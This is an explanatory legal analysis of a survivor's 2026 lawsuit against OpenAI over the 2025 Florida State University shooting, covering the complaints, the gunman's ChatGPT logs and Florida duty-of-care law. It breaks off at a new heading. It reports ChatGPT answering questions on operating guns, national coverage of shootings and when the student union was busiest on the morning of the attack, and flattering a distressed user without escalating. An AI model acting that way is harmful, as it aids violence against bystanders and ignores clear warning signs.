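# The Florida State University shooting survivor's lawsuit against OpenAI

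## The shooting, the survivor and her lawsuit

On 26 August 2026 Reese Gourley sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, in the federal court in Tallahassee, Florida. Gourley survived the mass shooting at Florida State University (FSU) on 17 April 2025, in which two people died. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that OpenAI knowingly released a dangerously flawed product. She wants compensation for her injuries, plus punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is responsible for the shooting, and no court has found the company liable for it. Phoenix Ikner, the FSU student charged with the shooting, has pleaded not guilty.

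Gourley was a bystander, and her claim does not depend on any dealings of her own with OpenAI. The person she blames for shooting her used the company's chatbot but was not an employee or agent of OpenAI. Courts are used to suits against a gunman and suits by customers injured by a defective product, but hers is neither. It is difficult mostly because a crime came between OpenAI's conduct and her injury.

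### The attack of 17 April 2025

Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the two men killed, filed her own suit against OpenAI, and Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) describes the attack in detail. By that account, Ikner drove into a campus parking garage at about 11:00 a.m. and stayed in and around his car for most of an hour. At about 11:57 he drove to a service road beside the Student Union. He set out with a shotgun, but it failed to fire. He went back to the car for a handgun and wounded two students on the lawn outside. Then he went into the building, chased the people inside and kept shooting. Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, and Robert Morales died there. Ikner came out at around noon and refused to obey police, who shot and injured him and took him into custody.

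Chabba, 45, was a regional vice president of Aramark, a dining contractor at FSU, and was visiting the campus that day. Morales, 57, was the university's dining coordinator, according to EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026). By Joshi's times, the shooting lasted about three minutes, so OpenAI could have done nothing useful once it had begun. Any action Gourley thinks the company should have taken had to come before the shooting, based on the conversations alone.

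News reports differ on how many people survived with wounds. *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*, a CNN report by Gold (2026), gives six. Joshi gives five, and so do Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting* and Field (2026), who covered Gourley's suit for the legal news service Law360. Five is the better figure for gunshot wounds, because EIN Presswire, the most specific of these sources, reports that five people were hit and recovered. Gold does not explain the figure of six, but the sixth person may have been hurt in another way. A grand jury indicted Ikner on two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, but these charges do not settle the number because prosecutors can charge attempted murder over a shot that missed.

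Ikner faces the death penalty if a jury convicts him. A judge has agreed to move his trial from 19 October 2026 to June 2027. Gourley's suit is a separate proceeding with a lower standard of proof. She has to show that her version is more likely than not, while prosecutors must prove Ikner's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The verdict in his trial would not by itself decide whether OpenAI is liable. The delay could still affect her, because the witnesses and records in the two cases overlap and Ikner has good reason to refuse to testify in her suit while he awaits a capital trial.

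### What Gourley alleges

A complaint is the document that opens a civil suit. The plaintiff alleges facts in numbered paragraphs, then lists her "counts", each a separate legal claim with its own set of things to prove. It is one side's account, written by lawyers before anyone has testified under oath.

Gourley's complaint is 71 pages long. The law firm Fasig Brooks represents her, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026), a report by WFSU, the public broadcaster in Tallahassee. She was an FSU student at the time of the shooting, and the local television station WTXL describes her as a Pennsylvania resident. Her complaint calls Ikner only "the Shooter". In the passage WFSU quotes, he "chased down and shot" her, and she suffered life-threatening injuries and emotional distress. Joshi also describes the gunman chasing people inside the Student Union, but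 neither local report says where on campus Gourley was when she was shot.

Her factual case, as the two newsrooms report it, has two parts, the first of which concerns Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Gourley alleges that in the days and hours before the attack they discussed suicide, school shootings, political violence and notoriety, and that he uploaded pictures of weapons. She says they also discussed how the weapons worked and how lethal they were, what draws national attention, when the Student Union was busy, and what would follow a mass shooting at FSU. She says ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" and did not pass the conversations to a human reviewer or cut off his access.

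The other part goes back to May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. Gourley alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to beat Google to market by one day. She says employees protested, and that one later said the launch party had been planned before anyone knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the employee added, according to the complaint, as quoted by WTXL.

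The conversations bear on what OpenAI could have noticed about one user, while the account of the launch bears on how carefully the company behaved in general and, if a jury accepts it, on whether OpenAI deserves punishment. To link the launch to the conversations, Gourley will have to show that longer testing would have found the particular weakness she complains of. She will also have to show that the weakness was still there at the time of the shooting in April 2025, eleven months after the launch, since OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in the meantime.

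WFSU reports that she accuses OpenAI of "negligence and sycophancy". Only negligence is a legal claim. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or please its user, is a factual allegation about ChatGPT that might support a claim of careless design or of a defective product. Neither WFSU nor WTXL lists her counts. According to WTXL's summary, she calls GPT-4o a dangerously flawed product. That wording suggests she probably included a strict liability count, which would hold OpenAI liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, but neither report confirms this.

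WTXL reports that she seeks punitive damages and compensation for physical injuries, emotional trauma, medical expenses and lost earning capacity. Neither report gives a sum.

WTXL gives contradictory counts of the defendants. Its opening sentence says Gourley is suing OpenAI and "more than a dozen" affiliated companies, but two paragraphs later it says the complaint names eleven OpenAI-related entities. The second figure is more reliable because it is exact, the reporter attributed it to the complaint, and it matches the number of OpenAI companies Joshi had sued three months earlier.

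### The suits that came before hers

Gourley's is at least the fourth civil suit against OpenAI over the shooting. Joshi filed the first on 10 May 2026, and two other wounded students, Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins, each filed one on 14 July. All four plaintiffs filed at the same courthouse, and their complaints share much of their text. Lawyers for Morales's family said in April that they also planned to sue.

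The sentence about connecting the dots shows the overlap most clearly. The passage WFSU quotes from Gourley's complaint matches a paragraph in Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) word for word, except that it has "the Shooter's" where Mall's has "Ikner's". Both contain the same drafting error, an unneeded second "ChatGPT" halfway through the list of failures. Gourley's list of the topics Ikner raised, as reported by WTXL, follows the third and fourth paragraphs of Mall's complaint almost phrase by phrase. Both complaints open with the same line from James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general: "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." Joshi had used the image of the dots earlier, in May.

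This borrowing is not improper, since complaints are public and lawyers who sue over the same event do it all the time. But it does mean that the four complaints are not independent accounts. Joshi attributes her version of the conversations to chat logs that Florida police obtained, and where Gourley's and Mall's complaints share wording, the repetition adds no evidence. Repeating the Uthmeier line adds none either. It is a prosecutor's opinion about a hypothetical person, and a judge has no duty to accept it as fact. Mall relies on it more heavily than she should, arguing that OpenAI's conduct "plainly" justifies punitive damages because of the attorney general's statement.

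Shared paragraphs also do not prove shared claims. The table sets out what each plaintiff is known to have pleaded.

| Suit | Defendants | Claims against OpenAI | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi, May 2026 | Eleven OpenAI companies and Ikner | Negligence; gross negligence; strict liability for defective design; negligent design; failure to warn; wrongful death | Yes, under gross negligence |
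| Mall, July 2026 | Six OpenAI companies and Sam Altman | Negligent design; strict liability for design and for failure to warn; negligent failure to warn; negligent entrustment; negligent undertaking; aiding and abetting | Yes, though not from Altman for now |
| Gourley, August 2026 | Eleven OpenAI companies, per WTXL | Negligence, per WFSU; full list of counts not reported | Yes |

Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* names the same seven defendants as Mall's. Joshi is also suing Ikner for battery and wrongful death, as Observer Local News reported.

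Other plaintiffs may well rely on the legal theories behind three of Mall's counts. Negligent entrustment makes a person liable for lending a car to a friend he knows is drunk, for example. Mall applies it to Ikner's account, which OpenAI could have suspended, and says the company should have known he was dangerous. Negligent undertaking covers someone who voluntarily takes on a protective task and does it badly. OpenAI chose to monitor conversations for signs of violence, so on this theory it had to do so with reasonable care. Aiding and abetting requires the strongest evidence, because Mall must show that OpenAI actually knew what Ikner intended. She says the chat logs gave it that knowledge, but it is not obvious that a company knows what is in the text on its servers, and the rest of her complaint is about how OpenAI's systems failed to detect the danger. She also pleads wilful blindness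 as an alternative to actual knowledge, which the rules allow.

Joshi's losses differ from those in the other cases. She is suing on behalf of her husband's estate, herself and their two children for lost support and companionship, lost earnings, and medical and funeral costs. Gourley is suing for her own injuries and the harm to her future. The two cases can make the same argument about OpenAI's fault, but their damages are calculated almost entirely differently.

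Joshi sought punitive damages from OpenAI over the shooting in her second count, two months before Mall and Askins, whom WTXL wrongly reported as the first plaintiffs to do so. The detail about the GPT-4o launch in Gourley's complaint looks new. Joshi alleges that OpenAI ignored internal warnings about the model and cut its testing times, and Mall alleges that it under-resourced its safety teams, but neither woman's factual allegations include the race with Google or the launch party.

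The defendants are the other notable difference. OpenAI is a group of companies under a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, and a plaintiff who cannot see inside the group has good reason to sue all of it and use the evidence to establish which company did what. Some of the eleven defendants Joshi lists seem to have little connection to the harm. She describes Aestas Management Company as a shell that OpenAI set up in 2023 so that employees and shareholders could sell their shares. Mall dates the creation of OpenAI Group PBC, the main for-profit company, to a restructuring in October 2025, six months after the shooting, so it can be liable only as a successor for what earlier companies did.

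Gourley's suit has eleven defendants, the same number as Joshi's, while Mall's has six. Gourley's lawyers may well have taken the list from Joshi's complaint and much of the narrative from Mall's, but the matching number is weak evidence that the names are the same. Evidence about whether she is suing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is also limited. WTXL mentions him as a defendant in the July suits but not in its description of Gourley's, so he is probably not a defendant in hers. If so, she loses little on the main question, because any fault of Altman's in running OpenAI would count against the company anyway, and she doesn't have to prove that he was personally involved in the decisions she challenges.

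### Why a federal court will apply Florida law

In the United States, state law governs negligence and product liability, and most such cases go to state courts. Federal courts may take them under diversity jurisdiction when the two sides are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Congress created this jurisdiction so that people would not have to rely on the courts of an opponent's home state. Mall invokes it in her complaint. Gourley is from Pennsylvania, and Joshi and Mall place the companies in California, so Gourley's case fits the same pattern.

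The requirement means that no plaintiff may be a citizen of the same state as any defendant. Mall and Ikner are both Florida citizens, so she could not have sued him along with OpenAI in federal court. Joshi, a South Carolina citizen, could sue him and did. Gourley apparently could have too, though WTXL's report mentions only OpenAI entities as defendants. Several of the OpenAI defendants are limited liability companies, which the law treats as citizens of every state where one of their members is a citizen. Mall concedes that she does not know who the members are and pleads only a belief that none is a Florida citizen. Gourley would have a problem if any member were a citizen of Pennsylvania. Shared citizenship would probably force a plaintiff to drop a defendant or move to another court, but it would not decide whether OpenAI is to blame.

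In diversity cases, federal judges follow federal rules of procedure but must apply a state's substantive law, under the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*. They choose which state's law to apply by using the choice-of-law rules of the state where the court sits. Under Florida's rules, the law comes from the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which in an injury case is usually where the injury happened. The shooting, the victims' university and the accused gunman's use of ChatGPT were all in Florida, so Florida law will probably apply even though OpenAI is based in California.

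The federal judge must follow the Florida Supreme Court on any point of state law it has settled. It has not settled how the law treats a chatbot's part in a shooting, so the judge must predict what Florida's own courts would hold. That prediction does not bind Florida courts. On appeal, the federal appeals court can ask the Florida Supreme Court to answer an unsettled question, but a trial judge in Tallahassee cannot. Defences under federal law can still override a state-law claim. The First Amendment protects speech, and Section 230, a federal statute, shields online services from liability as publishers of content that others provide.

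### What a motion to dismiss tests

OpenAI has filed motions to dismiss in the FSU litigation. A defendant can file such a motion before any evidence comes in, arguing that the plaintiff's allegations, even if true, give her no legal claim. The judge assumes that the allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in her favour, and decides whether they amount to a plausible claim.

The judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations for now, but not its legal conclusions. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that a plaintiff cannot survive a motion to dismiss by reciting the elements of a claim and asserting that the defendant met them. Mall's allegation that Ikner asked when the Student Union was busiest is factual, so the judge must accept it at this stage. Her claim that OpenAI "knew or should have known" he was dangerous is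 a conclusion, and repeating it many times does not strengthen it. It stands only if the specific facts she alleges (which conversations, in what order, how close to the attack) would let a reasonable person draw that conclusion.

For the same reason, a motion to dismiss is poorly suited to resolving a dispute about what ChatGPT told Ikner. When Joshi sued, OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri told CNN that the chatbot had given factual answers from widely available public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", as Gold reported. Joshi alleges close to the opposite. A judge cannot weigh testimony at this stage to choose between them, but may read a document that is central to the complaint if nobody disputes that it is genuine. The chat logs could qualify. If they do, the judge will give their wording more weight than either side's description of it.

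If the motion fails, the parties move to discovery, in which each can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Discovery would be valuable to Gourley because OpenAI holds nearly all the information about how it tests its models and reviews flagged conversations. She would still have to prove her allegations to hold OpenAI liable. If the motion succeeds, the judge may let her rewrite the complaint and try again, or may end the case.

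### The questions the court must answer

Negligence and strict liability take different routes to the same place. Without a duty of care there is no negligence, but a strict liability claim could survive, because it turns on the state of the product. A failure to prove that ChatGPT helped cause the shooting would sink both. So would a federal defence that covers everything she complains of. With that in mind, the questions come in roughly this order:

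1. What did Ikner and ChatGPT discuss, and when? The judge takes Gourley's version as given on a motion to dismiss. At trial she has to prove it from the logs.

2. Did OpenAI owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care, to people whom one of its users might attack? This is for the judge to decide. OpenAI has argued against one woman's suit that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, in the summary given by Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

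3. If it did, was OpenAI careless? Much here depends on whether a reasonable monitoring system would have picked out these conversations and sent them to a human reviewer in time.

4. Is ChatGPT a "product" in the legal sense at all, and if so, was GPT-4o defective? OpenAI disputes even the first half, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, which concerns three of the FSU suits. The question matters to Gourley to the extent that she has pleaded strict liability.

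5. Did ChatGPT's answers, or OpenAI's failure to act on the conversations, help bring about the shooting? And was the connection close and foreseeable enough to count as a proximate cause, the kind to which the law attaches liability, when a deliberate crime came in between?

6. Does the First Amendment or Section 230 protect OpenAI even if Gourley is right about the rest? OpenAI can raise these defences at the outset, so a judge may reach them well before anyone has proved a fact.

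7. What is her injury worth in money, how much of that should OpenAI pay when another person fired the gun, and was the company's conduct bad enough for punitive damages on top?

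## What the chat records show

Prosecutors in Tallahassee hold more than a year of messages between Ikner's account and ChatGPT, and several newsrooms have read copies. The messages are the best evidence of what OpenAI could have known about him. The complaints are less useful because the plaintiffs' lawyers mix quotations from the messages with their own conclusions.

### Where the records come from

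OpenAI told the Florida Phoenix, a news site, that it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, identified an account it believed to be Ikner's and gave the police the information on its own initiative. It did not tell the Phoenix when it contacted the police. The Phoenix's reading of the messages appears in WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026).

By 31 July 2025, prosecutors had listed more than 270 OpenAI photographs and ChatGPT conversations as exhibits in the criminal case. The Tallahassee station WCTV reported this figure in a story that WBBJ also ran, as *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim*. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports more than 200 AI messages, perhaps because WCTV's figure includes photographs.

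Florida's public-records law generally makes evidence public once prosecutors have given it to the defence. In April 2026 the State Attorney's Office gave reporters the messages. WCTV published first, and the Phoenix, CBS and the Orlando station WKMG also obtained copies. Their accounts are useful because the reporters, unlike the plaintiffs' lawyers and OpenAI, had nothing to gain from the suits.

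The full record is far larger than the list of exhibits. The Phoenix counted more than 13,000 messages going back to March 2024, and News4JAX's *1 year after FSU shooting, records reveal suspect's ChatGPT messages* (2026) gives the same number. FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* reports more than 16,000 interactions over roughly 18 months, but that period would begin in October 2023, five months before the earliest message the Phoenix found. The lower figure is more reliable and amounts to more than thirty messages a day.

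At trial, someone will have to show that Ikner typed the user's messages in the chats. OpenAI says only that it "believed" the account was associated with him. His authorship should not be hard to prove, because the user uploaded pictures of himself several times a month.

### From March 2024 to the night before the attack

Most of the record is ordinary. Ikner asked ChatGPT almost daily about homework, clothes, haircuts, weight loss and women. It helped him decide to go to FSU, according to Joshi's complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). He was also lonely and depressed, and told the chatbot that women rejected him and that he did not fit in. He made many suicidal remarks, the first in late March 2024, within weeks of the earliest message, and the last on the morning of the shooting.

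He also brought up extremist politics early on. About a year before the attack, he asked whether Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people by bombing a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, had been right. WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) reports that he asked about McVeigh again in August and October 2024. He said he identified with fascists, and he asked about Hitler, the Confederacy and the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump. Some of his questions about terrorism were about the plot of a video game.

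In March 2025 he moved from terrorism in general to mass shootings. He asked about the killings at Columbine High School in 1999 and Virginia Tech in 2007, and whether the gunmen counted as terrorists. Joshi adds two more shootings that he discussed that month, one at a Christian school in Nashville and one at FSU in 2014.

According to Police1's *Florida State University campus shooting records show police response*, WCTV read the discussions as turning toward violence only days before the shooting. That is wrong if "violence" includes other people's crimes, because WKMG dates Ikner's questions about Columbine and Virginia Tech to March. It may be right if "violence" means only violence in which Ikner himself might take part. Among the questions these newsrooms date, the earliest about a future shooting at FSU came on the morning of the attack.

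The questions about guns are harder to date. Ikner got a shotgun and a pistol from his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy, and uploaded photographs of them and of ammunition. ChatGPT identified what was in the pictures and answered his questions about how to load and operate guns, what ammunition to use, suppressors and lethality. Joshi says that Ikner uploaded the photographs "at different times", but neither Joshi nor Mall, in her complaint, *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), gives dates. The dates are important to Gourley because a picture of a deputy's gun sent by her stepson would have meant little on its own in 2024, but a good deal more in the week of the attack, after questions about school shootings.

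He also asked whether a suicide would make the news in Tallahassee, and what would happen if the person were an FSU student. Mall's lawyers link these questions to an interest in notoriety, but a suicidal student wondering whether anyone would notice could equally have asked them. ChatGPT had a reason to point him to help in either case.

Days before the shooting, he told ChatGPT that he was struggling with his mental health, and it replied warmly. On the night of 16 April, he told it that God had given up on him.

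### The last morning

On 17 April Ikner again expressed suicidal thoughts, then asked, "If there was a shooting at FSU, how would the country react?" ChatGPT replied within two seconds. He asked about the most recent school shooting and why it had not been on television. At 9:27 a.m. he asked what it takes for a shooting to get national coverage, and about a minute later he asked the same about FSU. ChatGPT answered both questions.

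Over the next two and a half hours he asked how to operate the two guns, whether most school shooters are convicted, whether Florida has maximum security prisons and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT answered these too, and the shooting took place within the busy period it had given him. At 11:54 he last messaged ChatGPT, asking how to operate the shotgun. It gave him detailed instructions and offered to adjust them if he had a different model. He fired his first shot at 11:57, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026).

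Accounts of those final minutes conflict. WKMG's reporter says the last question was about the student union, but the Phoenix gives a time for the shotgun question, and WCTV also places it three minutes before the shooting. According to Joshi, Ikner left the parking garage at about 11:57, parked beside the union and only then asked ChatGPT about the shotgun. That cannot be right if the logged time is correct. According to Mall, he left the garage minutes after logging off, which fits the log much better.

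The timing affects how useful each exchange is to Gourley. Nobody could have read the 11:54 message, understood it and got police to the union before the first shot. The exchanges at 9:27 left about two and a half hours in which to do that.

### What ChatGPT declined and when it pointed to help

When Ikner expressed distress, ChatGPT told him that it could not diagnose him, described the symptoms of depression and suggested that he see a counsellor. Joshi concedes that it advised him to find a therapist and twice gave him the standard suicide-hotline message, though she stresses that he had asked about suicide many times. Her concession is fairly good evidence because it does not help her case. WCTV found that ChatGPT mentioned 988, the national crisis line, at least once. WKMG describes a reply that recommended a crisis line without giving a number, so the two stations were probably reading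 different conversations.

ChatGPT refused some requests. Three days before the attack, it broke off a sexual role-play when Ikner asked for something it would not write. But none of the accounts describes it refusing a question about a shooting at FSU, and Mall alleges that it did not refuse when Ikner asked on the last day what would happen if there were one. WCTV also found no sign that it confronted him about his suicidal thoughts, the campus or the guns.

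ChatGPT came close to questioning Ikner's intentions once. After a safety warning about ammunition, it asked him "what you're planning on using it for", but it asked so that it could recommend a suitable gun or ammunition, and it went on answering his questions. The Phoenix does not report Ikner's reply.

The messages also give a mixed picture of what ChatGPT remembered between conversations. In one of its last supportive replies, it recalled that he had recently become a Christian. It had also told him that a relationship with a 15-year-old girl he had met online would be illegal, but it later helped him word a request for private pictures from an online girlfriend who may have been the same girl. The Phoenix could not tell whether ChatGPT had lost track of her age or had treated her as a different person. Gourley's complaint that it "failed to connect the dots" plausibly describes these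 exchanges, but they do not establish that OpenAI had a system capable of connecting them or a duty to build one.

### Where lawyers and officials go further than the messages

Bakari Sellers, a lawyer for Joshi, said Ikner and ChatGPT "planned this shooting together" (CBS News, *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting*). Uthmeier said ChatGPT gave the gunman "significant advice", including on what type of gun to use (CBS News, *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role*). State authorities also said it gave him information on when and where to find the most victims (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). The table compares these claims, and one from Joshi's complaint, with the messages that reporters and plaintiffs have described.

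| Claim | Made by | What the reported messages contain |
|---|---|---|
| Ikner and ChatGPT planned the attack together | Sellers | Questions from Ikner and answers from ChatGPT, with no message that lays out a plan |
| ChatGPT advised him on which gun to use | Uthmeier | Photographs of guns he had obtained, and questions about how they worked and how lethal they were |
| ChatGPT gave him a time and place | State authorities, per Martin | A question about the busiest time at a building that Ikner named |
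| ChatGPT helped convince him that violence can be necessary | Joshi | Flattery and support on personal matters, but no quoted answer endorsing violence |

Uthmeier's prosecutors have the whole record and may have seen unpublished exchanges. But he was describing what the Florida Attorney General's Office called an "initial review" of the logs in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. The published messages come closest to supporting the claim about the student union. ChatGPT did tell the user when it would be full, though he had chosen the place himself.

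Joshi's claim about encouragement has the weakest support. She says ChatGPT "inflamed" Ikner's delusions, but a warm reply about his loneliness does not endorse murder. The best test would be ChatGPT's answer when Ikner asked whether McVeigh was right. Joshi, WKMG and the Phoenix all mention Ikner's interest in McVeigh, but none reports the answer. If ChatGPT said McVeigh was right, or even treated the idea as reasonable, the allegation of sycophancy would be much stronger.

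Even the quotations in the complaints need checking. The Joshi and Mall complaints both present ChatGPT's answer to the question about how the country would react as a direct quotation, but the two versions differ after an identical opening. The Phoenix's summary of the answer includes details that are in Mall's version and missing from Joshi's, so Joshi's lawyers probably condensed the text. Mall's lawyers seem to have used the answer twice, once in full and once in a paraphrase close to Joshi's wording, which they describe as something ChatGPT "allegedly" said on the day of the shooting. A reader could easily mistake these for two separate conversations.

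The plaintiffs may have fixed such passages by now by amending their complaints, though this would not change the messages themselves. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a number of amended complaints over the shooting, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

### Did Ikner ever say that he intended to attack?

On the evidence published so far, Ikner probably did not tell ChatGPT that he was going to shoot anyone. WCTV, WKMG and the Phoenix all had the messages, and none of them reports such a statement. Joshi and Mall do not quote one either when they set out the conversations. They would have had good reason to, because an explicit threat would be the strongest evidence in either case, and would help Mall most because of her aiding-and-abetting claim.

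Both women rely on inference instead. Joshi alleges that the conversations "cumulatively" would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was contemplating imminent harm to others. Mall says that together they should have raised unmistakable red flags. The quoted messages are questions, and the one about the country's reaction is hypothetical, but CyberScoop's description of Joshi's allegations, which includes that he was "actively planning acts of violence on ChatGPT", can easily suggest that he announced a plan.

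The record is clearer in a different case. The Phoenix reports that the person who killed eight people at a school in British Columbia in February 2026 had told ChatGPT about plans for the attack.

This conclusion could change. Reporters may have missed something in the 13,000 messages, and they have not reported how Ikner replied when ChatGPT asked about his plans for the ammunition. He did make explicit suicidal remarks, but those did not say that he wanted to kill anyone else.

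The lack of a stated plan supports OpenAI's argument, reported by Law360, that it could not have known. That argument is strong for most of the thirteen months, because students ask about Columbine, gun owners ask about guns, and many people ask when a building is busy. It is weaker for the last morning. Within a few hours, the user expressed suicidal thoughts and asked about a shooting on his own campus and the publicity it would get, what happens to school shooters, how to operate two guns, and when the union would be full. Hindsight makes the pattern look clearer than it was, but a person who read those messages together at the time would have had good reason to be alarmed, even without a threat.

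Gourley therefore has to argue that OpenAI should have inferred his intention. The summary of her allegations in WTXL's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* is consistent with that argument and does not mention him stating his intention.

### The pistol and the model

The first of two gaps in the record that could affect her suit concerns the pistol. According to the July complaints, ChatGPT identified the pistol in a photograph as one calibre, but other accounts give a different calibre. ChatGPT may have misidentified the pistol, or Ikner may have photographed a gun he did not use in the attack. In that case, the photograph would still be evidence of his interest in guns, but not that he had shown ChatGPT the pistol used in the attack. Police records of the recovered weapon should settle the point.

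The second gap is that the published accounts of the messages do not identify which model answered Ikner. It matters more than the first because Gourley blames GPT-4o specifically, and OpenAI ran more than one model inside ChatGPT during these months. Mall refers only to "the model utilized by Ikner". Joshi mentions both GPT-4o and a preview of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, without identifying which one Ikner used.

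GPT-4o cannot have written every reply in the record, because OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024, about two months after the messages begin. An earlier model must have answered Ikner's first suicidal remarks. The conversations that matter most to Gourley came in March and April 2025, when GPT-4o was in wide use. It may well have produced those answers, but she will need more than the dates to prove it. OpenAI's records should show which model generated each reply, and if her suit survives the motion to dismiss, her lawyers should make them one of their first requests.

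## Did OpenAI owe a duty to people its user might attack?

Florida common law starts from a rule that favours OpenAI, which is that a person generally has no duty to control someone else or to warn the people he might hurt. In *Boynton v. Burglass*, Judge Jorgenson (1991) set out the usual exception, under which a defendant can owe such a duty if he has a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. A relationship with the attacker counts only if the defendant has the right or the ability to control him, as an institution does with disturbed children who live there. Florida courts also recognise certain relationships with the victim. Judge Gross (2020) listed those between a business and its customers, a hospital and its patients, and a school and its pupils in *Andrew Pollack, et al. vs Nikolas Jacob Cruz, et al*, a decision about the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida.

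Neither kind of relationship fits Gourley's case. FSU had one with her because she was a student, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI could control Ikner's account and the answers he got, but not where he went or what he did with his guns.

She therefore has to show that OpenAI did more than fail to act. The sentence about connecting the dots that WFSU quotes from her complaint does little to help her show this, because it describes only failures to act. Judges are much more willing to find a duty when the defendant's own conduct added to the danger. ChatGPT's answers are that kind of conduct, so her argument on duty should begin with them.

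### The risk that ChatGPT's answers created

Gourley's best precedent is the case of Thomas McCain, who was operating a mechanical trencher when its blade struck one of Florida Power's buried electric cables. A company employee had marked where it was safe to dig, and there was some evidence that McCain was digging inside the marked area. A jury awarded him $175,000, after a 30 per cent reduction for his own carelessness. An appeal court overturned the award because it thought the injury was unforeseeable, but the Florida Supreme Court restored it.

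Justice Kogan (1992) explained in *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation* that the appeal court had treated two separate questions as one. Duty depends on whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable "zone of risk", a general threat of harm to others. Whether the defendant could have foreseen the particular injury is part of proximate cause, which the jury normally decides. A judge who finds that the defendant probably created a foreseeable zone of risk cannot rule that there was no duty.

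This distinction helps Gourley. OpenAI's argument that it could not have known the gunman's plans mostly concerns the particular injury. To establish a duty under *McCain*, it should be enough that OpenAI could foresee the general danger that a chatbot that answers questions about guns, crowds and past shootings will sometimes answer a person who means to act on what he learns.

Kogan also treated Florida Power's extensive precautions as a sign that it understood the danger. A court could draw the same inference about OpenAI, which trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests. The inference bears only on whether a duty existed, so a company can still use its precautions to argue that it was careful.

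Gourley needs to show that before April 2025 OpenAI knew, or had good reason to know, that ChatGPT could help a violent user. Internal test results would be the best evidence. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* quotes OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The plaintiffs describe something close to this, but OpenAI published the statement in August 2025, four months after the shooting. The company wrote that it had learned this "over time", which suggests that it knew earlier but doesn't establish when.

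Under *McCain*, a defendant can owe a duty even when someone else commits the crime. In a 2014 case described by the law blog Appellate Strategist, Reider got into an altercation with a drinking companion, Dorsey, and blocked his way out. A third man then struck Dorsey from behind with a weapon. The Florida Supreme Court held that Reider owed Dorsey a duty of care. Reider, however, was present and physically kept Dorsey within the attacker's reach.

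OpenAI can point to *James v. Meow Media* (2002), which is much closer on its facts. In 1997 Michael Carneal, aged 14, killed three students at a high school in Kentucky. The victims' parents sued companies behind violent video games, a film and websites he had used. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit. It held that under Kentucky law the companies could not reasonably have foreseen the shooting, because millions of people shoot characters on a screen and almost none shoot classmates. The decision does not bind a court applying Florida law, but a judge in Tallahassee may well find the reasoning persuasive, since most people who ask about a gun or a notorious murder are also harmless.

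The cases differ in what each company received from its customer. The game makers sold the same game to everyone and never heard from Carneal. Ikner typed questions to ChatGPT, which composed its answers for him, and on the last morning he asked about a shooting on his own campus. *Meow Media* helps OpenAI much less if Gourley can keep the judge focused on those exchanges. But she is in nearly the same position as the Kentucky parents if she relies on the general claim that ChatGPT flatters and engages its users.

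The Parkland decision is a more serious obstacle because it is recent and from Florida. The representatives of Meadow Pollack, a student who died there, sued Henderson Behavioral Health. The clinic had treated the gunman, Nikolas Cruz, at various times from 2009. In 2016 school counsellors told Henderson they feared Cruz would hurt himself and others. Henderson's staff met him and told the police that he was not a risk. Gross held that Henderson owed the students no duty. He wrote that the danger must be foreseeable and the defendant must also be in a position to control it.

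Gourley has two good replies. Henderson had stopped treating Cruz more than thirteen months before his attack, whereas ChatGPT was still answering questions from Ikner's account three minutes before the first shot. OpenAI could also control whatever risk its own answers added, even though it could not control Ikner.

Gourley also has to propose a limit on the duty. If giving factual answers from public sources, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did, is enough to create a duty to every possible victim, then search engines, libraries and publishers of gun manuals have one too. Gross described duty as partly a matter of public policy, in which a court weighs how foreseeable the harm was against the burden of preventing it. Gourley could argue for a narrower duty, owed only when a user's own messages contain several serious warning signs. That would exclude libraries, but she would then have to address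 what OpenAI could have known about Ikner, a question *McCain* had otherwise let her postpone.

### A rifle for a drunken customer

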